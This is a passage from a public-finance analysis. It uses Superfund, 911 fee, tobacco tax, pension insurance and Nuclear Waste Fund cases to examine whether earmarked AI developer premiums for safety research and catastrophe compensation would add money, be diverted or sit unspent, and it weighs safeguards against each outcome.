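Cleanups were also becoming more expensive. Several "mega sites", which cost an average of about $140 million each, had moved from planning to construction around the same time. By February 2002, construction was complete at 777 of the non-federal sites on the list, or 59% (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and the remaining sites may well have been harder to clean up. Congress made things worse by cutting the president's 2004 request by $132 million, half of the $263 million shortfall that House Democratic staff estimated for that year,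 though EPA disputed some of their figures.

The appropriation then stayed roughly flat in dollars, at $1.25 billion in 2005 and around $1.2 billion a year just before the taxes returned, so inflation reduced its real value for well over a decade. A tax fixed in cents per barrel would have lost value too. Still, the period suggests that a legislature will replace enough lost earmarked money to keep a programme alive but not to keep it growing.

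### What happened when they came back

Congress revived the chemical taxes at double the old rates from July 2022 until the end of 2031. It revived the petroleum tax permanently from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation. It did not revive the corporate tax. EPA can now spend the receipts without waiting for an appropriation. Congress also gave the programme a one-off $3.5 billion from general revenue to cover the first years.

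The early forecasts were far too high. The budget for fiscal year 2024 predicted $1.69 billion from chemicals and $858 million from petroleum. A year later, the estimates had fallen to $473 million and $732 million, less than half the original total. For 2025, EPA forecast about $2.17 billion, but the Treasury collected $1.61 billion. The 2024 chemical estimate was too high by a factor of more than three even though officials had data on chemical production and a history of collecting almost the same taxes, neither of which would exist for AI premiums.

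Congress then cut Superfund's annual appropriation, as displacement theory predicts. For 2025, the Biden administration proposed paying for emergency cleanups and enforcement entirely from the taxes. It asked for $300 million of ordinary money for long-term cleanups because the taxes had brought in so little. Committees in both chambers suggested broadly similar cuts. The Trump administration has continued the policy, and the annual appropriation for 2026 was only $283 million, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). It included nothing for long-term cleanups or the main enforcement programme. For 2027 the White House requested $290 million. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* says that Superfund cleanup needs no more because $1.7 billion of taxes is coming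 in.

Before the taxes returned, the programme got about $1.2 billion a year. In 2026 it had $1.89 billion, of which $283 million came from Congress and $1.61 billion from the taxes. By this rough calculation, the taxes came with an increase of about $690 million, or 43 cents for each dollar of tax. If the $1.2 billion had grown by 20% to keep up with prices, the gain would be only 28 cents. Both figures leave out the one-off $3.5 billion, nearly all of which EPA had committed by October 2025. They also measure money available rather than work done, and EPA began the 2026 fiscal year with another $1.2 billion of tax receipts it had not yet committed, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*.

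These numbers are close to the lottery estimates, but the mechanism is different. The Superfund earmark is larger than the old appropriation, so the programme's funding would have risen to $1.61 billion even if Congress had cut its own contribution to nothing. Congress has cut that contribution by about three-quarters. Most extra tax money should now add to cleanups, because there is little left to cut, but a bad year for chemical sales would reduce the programme's funding unless Congress put general revenue back.

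Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the taxes were for. People who wanted more cleanup got some, while those who wanted industry to pay instead of taxpayers got nearly everything they asked for. An AI premium has the same two groups of supporters, and they could vote for the same earmark with one group expecting it to add money and the other expecting it to replace taxpayers' money.

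### What AI premiums could displace

Safety research has so little public funding that Congress could not displace much at first. According to an anonymous forum post, all current spending on AI safety comes to less than about $290 million. If that is right, a $1.5 billion research budget would add at least $1.21 billion, or 81 cents on the dollar, even if Congress cut all existing public funding. Because existing funding is so small, a promise not to cut it would also be easier to check than a similar promise was for schools.

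That advantage would probably shrink. Suppose growing public concern would have led Congress to vote $2 billion a year for safety research by 2032. A $1.5 billion earmark might then add nothing, because Congress could top it up with only $500 million, and the budget would show no cut. The earmark could also replace existing funding for neighbouring programmes. EPA now pays for enforcement out of the Superfund taxes, and Congress could similarly decide that cybersecurity grants or the salaries of government model testers count as safety research. To prevent this, the law would need a fairly narrow definition of what the money can buy.

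The loss of private funding may be a bigger worry than the loss of public funding. The lottery and Superfund figures measure what governments did with their own budgets, but much of today's safety research happens inside AI companies. A developer that got a grant for work it had already planned could spend its own money on something else, including a larger model. Donors might also give less if they think the government is now handling the problem. Giving the money to an independent institute would avoid most of the substitution by developers, but perhaps little of the drop in donations.

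Compensation is almost the reverse case, because the money it might displace doesn't exist until after a disaster. Suppose Congress would vote $200 billion for victims of an AI catastrophe. If a fund already holds $50 billion, Congress might vote only $150 billion, and the victims would receive the same total. Developers would have paid a quarter of it in place of taxpayers, which is fairer, but the fund would have helped the victims only by paying them sooner. Under Trout's indemnity, the fund would in principle replace Treasury money dollar for dollar, since the Treasury would owe the victims the same amount anyway.

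A compensation fund would add most after accidents too small or obscure for Congress to notice, when victims would otherwise have to rely on a lawsuit. After a famous disaster, it might leave victims worse off. Voters who had heard about the fund for years might assume it was enough, much as a visible lottery can persuade them that schools have enough money. If that led Congress to approve $100 billion instead of $150 billion, victims would be $50 billion worse off than without the fund.

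## Would a fund be spent on something else or left unspent?

Even when an earmark brings in new money, the money may never reach its purpose. This can happen in four ways:

- The legislature moves the money into the general budget.
- It spends the money on other programmes and describes them as part of the stated purpose.
- It leaves the money in the fund, but the receipts make the deficit look smaller, so it spends more elsewhere.
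- It collects the money and never lets anyone spend it.

The term "raiding" covers all of these except the last.

### Phone fees that pay for other things

Most Americans with a phone pay a fee of about a dollar a month per line towards the 911 emergency service. Every year, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tells Congress which states spent the money on something else. According to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024), states and territories collected $4.03 billion in 2023. The FCC could identify $215.7 million, or 5.35% of the total, that three states had diverted.

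New York law sends 41.7% of the state's "Public Safety Communications Surcharge" to the general fund. That share came to $109 million in 2023. The FCC has objected to this since its first report in 2009. According to the Empire Center's *The 411 on New York’s 911 Skim*, New York responds that it can spend the money on more than 911 because of the fee's name.

New Jersey collected $131.2 million in 911 fees and spent $24.7 million on 911. The other 81% went to programmes such as the state police, National Guard support, and urban search and rescue. New Jersey told the FCC that it had diverted nothing. Because these programmes all relate to emergencies, this kind of diversion is harder to prove than a transfer to the general fund. Some local governments in Nevada used the fees to buy police body cameras, as state law allows.

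"AI safety" is a much vaguer purpose than running a 911 call centre, so relabelling would be even harder to prove.

The 5.35% figure suggests that most states keep their promise, which is fairly good news for earmarks. But the FCC can count only what states disclose. It left out the rest of New York's surcharge because the state had not shown how it spent the money. The fees also cover only about half the cost of 911 nationally. A state that pays much of the rest from general revenue could cut that contribution without the FCC recording a diversion.

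States now divert 911 fees less often. In 2018, five states diverted $197.9 million of just over $2.6 billion in fees, or about 7.6%, according to the FCC (2019). West Virginia and Rhode Island are no longer listed as diverting fees. Penalties may have helped, since states that divert fees can lose federal grants. West Virginia received none of the $109 million available in 2019, according to NGA's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells 911 technology. Congress would not face this penalty for diverting money from an AI fund, because there is no higher government to withhold grants from it.

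### California's tobacco tax

In 1988, California voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents. It reserved 20% of the new revenue for health education and 5% for research on tobacco-related disease. Another 35% went to hospital services, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Legislative Mandate for Tobacco Control*. The tax raised more than $572 million in the 1990 fiscal year (Los Angeles Times, 1991), so the education programme should have received about $114 million.

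In the early years, tobacco education got only 14.7% of the revenue, about $30 million a year below the voters' figure if revenue stayed at the 1990 level. By 1996, the governor and legislature had diverted $280 million from education and research to medical services. Medical care was already one of the tax's purposes, so they could present this as a change of priorities within the same health programme. Campaigners sued over $200 million of the money, but the state's supreme court declined to review the case, according to California Healthline's *State Supreme Court to Decide Smokers’ Rights Under State Law*.

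The tobacco companies had an interest in the outcome because the education money paid for advertisements against their product, while medical care did them no such harm. Their political spending in California rose from $790,000 in the 1985–86 election cycle to $7.6 million in 1991–92. AI developers would have a similar interest if their premiums funded research that might show their models were more dangerous than people thought. They would have less reason to lobby against a reserve for victims.

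### Pension premiums that Congress counts twice

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency, insures company pensions. Employers pay it premiums, which it can use only for its insurance programme. But the premiums count as income in the federal budget.

In 2013, Congress passed a budget deal that relaxed limits on other spending and raised pension insurance premiums. The basic annual premium rose from $49 per plan member in 2014 to $64 in 2016. The Congressional Budget Office expected the premium changes to raise about $7.9 billion over ten years. The federal pension insurer kept the money for pensions, but in the budget accounts the same money also helped to offset spending unrelated to pensions.

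Congress went further in 2015, when it moved the due date for 2025 premiums from October to September. This brought the payments into the last fiscal year of the ten-year period CBO was using to estimate the law's cost. The change made the deficit over that period look smaller but did nothing for pensioners.

AI premiums would be a bigger temptation, since the $50 billion in the running example is more than six times the 2013 increase. Suppose Congress is willing to accept a deficit of $1.8 trillion. Once the premiums arrive, it can legally spend another $5 billion a year elsewhere and still report the same deficit. After ten years, the compensation fund holds $50 billion of Treasury securities, as the law requires, and its accounts look the same as if the government had saved the premiums. But the government owes investors $50 billion more than if it had saved them.

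Better budget rules could remove much of the temptation to spend the premiums on something else. CBO estimates the expected cost of federal terrorism insurance, even though the programme will probably pay nothing in a given year. If the budget recorded the AI indemnity's expected cost of $5 billion a year beside the $5 billion of premiums, the two would cancel out and leave no apparent room for other spending.

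### Tests of whether Congress saves trust-fund surpluses

Economists have tried to measure how often Congress spends trust fund surpluses. An extra dollar in a trust fund should make no difference to the rest of the budget if Congress saves it, but should add a dollar to the deficit elsewhere if Congress spends it.

Kent Smetters applied this test to Social Security in *Is the Social Security Trust Fund Worth Anything?* (2003). He found no evidence that its surpluses had reduced the government's debt to the public and, if anything, they seemed to have increased it. Sita Nataraj and John Shoven looked at federal trust funds more broadly in *Has the Unified Budget Undermined the Federal Government Trust Funds?* (2004) and concluded that larger deficits elsewhere had offset the funds' surpluses since the government adopted the unified budget in the late 1960s. The unified budget combines trust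 funds with everything else in a single headline figure, so a surplus in one fund can hide a deficit in another programme.

The main dispute is over cause and effect. Social Security's surpluses grew after a reform in 1983, while tax cuts and military spending were increasing the deficit in the rest of the budget. Congress might have made those choices even without the surpluses. Smetters's result is also suspiciously strong, because it is hard to see why an extra dollar in a trust fund would lead Congress to borrow more than a dollar. It seems more likely that something else affected both the surpluses and the borrowing. With only one budget a year, researchers have too few observations to settle the matter.

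The 2000 fiscal year is at least one clear counterexample. The budget was in surplus even without Social Security, and the government was paying down its debt. Politicians in both parties were then promising to put Social Security's money in a "lockbox", but the rest of the budget was back in deficit a year later.

These studies give reason to doubt that a growing balance in an AI fund would mean the government is saving more, though they don't prove that Congress would spend the whole surplus. It would also be hard to check afterwards, because $5 billion is less than 0.1% of federal spending.

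### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The Nuclear Waste Fund is the best-known example of money the government collected but hardly used. Under a 1982 law, nuclear plant operators signed contracts with the Department of Energy in which they agreed to pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and the government agreed to start taking their used fuel in 1998. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year would have paid about $10 through its bills. The fee brought in nearly $750 million a year, according to Power Magazine.

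In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site the Department of Energy could consider for a permanent nuclear waste repository. Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. Under its new strategy, the administration did not expect to have a repository anywhere until 2048.

The table uses figures from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*.

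| | 1983 to September 2025 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from nuclear plant operators | $21.8 billion | $8 million |
| Interest and other gains | $37.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Received from the government for military waste | $3.8 billion | Almost nothing |
| Spent on Yucca Mountain and related work | $7.5 billion | $2 million |
| Other spending | $4.0 billion | $20 million |
| Balance | $51.4 billion | Up $1.9 billion |

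The programme has spent only 18% of its income since 1983. Most of that income has been interest from the Treasury, so the size of the balance is a poor guide to how much the industry contributed.

The Department of Energy can't spend the money unless Congress appropriates it. A federal commission complained in 2012 that money for the repository had to compete with other programmes under the annual spending limits, although the operators had already paid for it. Congress now approves about $12 million a year to oversee the fund and look after the Yucca Mountain site, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

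The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews the repository's licence application, has relied on money left from earlier appropriations and could not use the fund's $51 billion. It had $13.5 million left when a court ordered it to resume the review in August 2013. By June 2025, it had $208,718 left, and it spent $376 that month, according to its *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

### How the waste fee fell to zero

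Plant operators and state utility regulators went to court to stop the fee. The law requires the energy secretary to determine every year whether the fee is too high or too low. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled that the secretary had not done so. It also said the department could not base its estimate on the cost of Yucca Mountain after giving up on the site.

The department returned with an estimate that the fund would end up with anything from a $2 trillion shortfall to a $4.9 trillion surplus, and said this range was too wide to show whether the fee was right. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, Silberman (2013) wrote for the court that the range was "absolutely useless". The court ordered the secretary to propose to Congress that the fee be cut to zero. Congress let the proposal stand, and operators stopped paying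 in May 2014.

The ruling returned no money and did not free the operators from eventually paying for disposal. If the government revives Yucca Mountain or Congress approves another plan, the department could start charging again. Meanwhile, the balance keeps growing from interest.

The operators have had more success with their contracts. The government missed the 1998 deadline, so they store the fuel at their plants and sue for the cost. An appeals court ruled in 2002 that the waste fund could not pay these damages, so the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays court awards against the government. The damages have passed $10 billion, nearly as much as the waste programme has ever spent. Taxpayers are therefore paying for the project's delays while the waste fund holds $51 billion for it.

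If payments from an AI compensation fund needed a vote, the money could sit unspent after a catastrophe. Congress would probably act faster to help victims than to open a nuclear waste repository that Nevada opposed, but it could still spend months arguing about who qualified. An AI research fund is closer to the nuclear case because it would have work to pay for every year, and a powerful senator could hold up the money.

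### What earmarks can commit a later government to

Money without an earmark is even easier to redirect, so some economists defend earmarks as a form of commitment. In Brett and Keen's model, a government earmarks environmental revenue so that a successor with other priorities can't waste it. Laura Marsiliani and Thomas Renström (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, show that a government may also need to guard against changing its own mind. The policy it prefers before people work and invest may not be the one it prefers afterwards. People who expect the change will act on that expectation, so promising the original policy does little good unless something binds the government to it.

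A student who starts a five-year doctorate in AI safety needs to believe that the field will still have funding when they finish. Congress might gain from promising the money today and then prefer to spend it on something more popular once the student has enrolled.

US law limits how far an earmark can solve this. Milne (2019), in *How Durable Is a Lockbox for Carbon Tax Revenue?*, quotes a Supreme Court ruling that one Congress cannot bind the next. A federal earmark therefore protects the money mainly by making any change public, so that the people who would lose out can object. Even that protection disappears if Congress uses the premiums to cut other taxes. Milne explains that the lockbox is then only a metaphor, because no account holds the money.

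An earmark strict enough to keep a fund from being spent on other things can also block sensible changes. The 1982 law and its amendments tied the waste programme to one repository, and when that plan collapsed, the department could not simply use the fund for another. In 2025, it paid for $7.9 million of interim storage work from general revenue while the waste fund earned nearly $2 billion. An AI law could become outdated much faster. If Congress reserved the research money for testing large language models, it might still be paying for those tests after a different kind of system had become the main danger.

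Defining the fund's purpose broadly avoids leaving money unspent, but makes it easier to relabel other spending as part of that purpose. Congress could instead define the purpose narrowly and let an independent board update the definition every few years, after public comment.

### Letting officials pay without a vote

In the running example, there is an 86% chance that the compensation fund has no claims in its first 30 years. Fifteen Congresses could change its rules in that time, so its safeguards have to work even when nobody is paying attention.

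The most basic safeguard is permanent authority to spend. Officials could then pay victims as soon as a catastrophe occurred, even if it had disrupted Congress. Officials already have this authority over revenue from Superfund's revived taxes, but not over the Nuclear Waste Fund.

Congress can still take the authority away or limit it. Since 2000, for example, it has capped how much the Crime Victims Fund, which collects criminal fines, can pay out each year, and has counted the delayed spending as a saving that makes room for other programmes. A compensation fund should have no annual cap, because it might have to pay out its whole balance in a few weeks. For research, a fixed budget voted for several years at a time would give laboratories some security while keeping the programme under Congress's control.

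### Giving victims a right to payment

The best protection for victims would be a legal right to payment that they could enforce in court. This right would not depend on the fund's balance, so victims would keep it even if Congress spent the money on something else. Nuclear operators had both an earmarked fund and a contract, and they recovered more than $10 billion through the contract but never got the repository that the fund was meant to pay for.

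The Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* makes the right look even stronger. The Affordable Care Act had promised to cover part of health insurers' losses, but Congress later barred the health department from paying them out of its main sources of money. The court ruled that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion, because Congress had withheld the money without repealing the promise.

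Congress could repeal a promise to compensate AI victims during decades without a catastrophe, when there would be no victims to object. But developers would object if the promise were part of the indemnity contracts they had paid for. If the government broke those contracts, it could owe damages, as it does to the nuclear operators. Victims would benefit most if the contracts named them as entitled to payment.

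Lawsuits are slow, and the nuclear operators have been suing for more than 25 years. A right to sue should therefore back up automatic payments rather than replace them.

### Keeping the money outside the budget

An outside body could hold the premiums, either a mutual owned by the developers or an independent public trust. If the premiums didn't count as federal income, they would not make the deficit look smaller, and Congress would have less reason to increase other spending. But budget officials look at who controls the money as well as who holds it. A private non-profit runs the FCC's fund for rural and low-income phone and internet service, yet the fund's money counts in the federal budget.

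Separate custody also gives someone a reason to defend the money. California has another tobacco tax, approved in 1998, whose revenue goes to state and county commissions for young children. In 2011, the state passed a law to shift $1 billion from the commissions to its own health services. Commissions in four counties sued within weeks, and Los Angeles prepared to follow, according to California Healthline's *First 5 Los Angeles Next in Line To File Lawsuit*. A judge struck the law down later that year. The commissions had lawyers, budgets and a clear interest in winning, all of which the future victims of an AI catastrophe would lack. A trustee with a duty to sue on their behalf could therefore be valuable.

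Custody matters less if victims already have an enforceable right against the Treasury. It would help a research institute more, because researchers would have no such right.

### Stopping the fee when the money goes unspent

The 2013 ruling suggests another safeguard, to stop charging when the government isn't using the money. This is fair to nuclear operators, who were paying for a service they did not receive. But AI developers would be indemnified from the first day, even if no one ever made a claim, so stopping the premium in years without claims would give them free cover.

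The nuclear law's annual test would also put an AI premium at risk, because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe easily differ by a factor of 100. If an agency had to determine each year whether the premium was too high or too low, developers could sue whenever experts disagreed widely, and a judge might suspend the premium, as happened with the nuclear fee.

Congress could keep charging developers the premium but send any research money that the institute had not committed within, say, three years to general revenue. The deadline should not be much shorter, because the institute might rush out weak grants to avoid losing the money. A compensation reserve should have no deadline.

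### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date, or sunset, makes Congress decide from time to time whether an earmark still makes sense. Governments seldom do this on their own. *The broken bridge of public finance* cites a "temporary" telephone tax from the New Deal that the United States did not repeal until 2006, and then only in part.

If the programme has an expiry date, it could lapse even if it works well because Congress can't agree on something else, as the Superfund taxes did for more than 26 years. AI developers could also exploit the deadline by offering to support renewal only in return for lower premiums.

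A ten-year sunset would suit the research earmark, since the field changes quickly and Congress could keep the premium in place while it debated a new use for the money. Victims' right to payment should last longer, because a model trained in 2030 might cause a disaster in 2045. The indemnity should therefore cover any model whose developer paid the premium when training it, even if Congress has since ended the programme.
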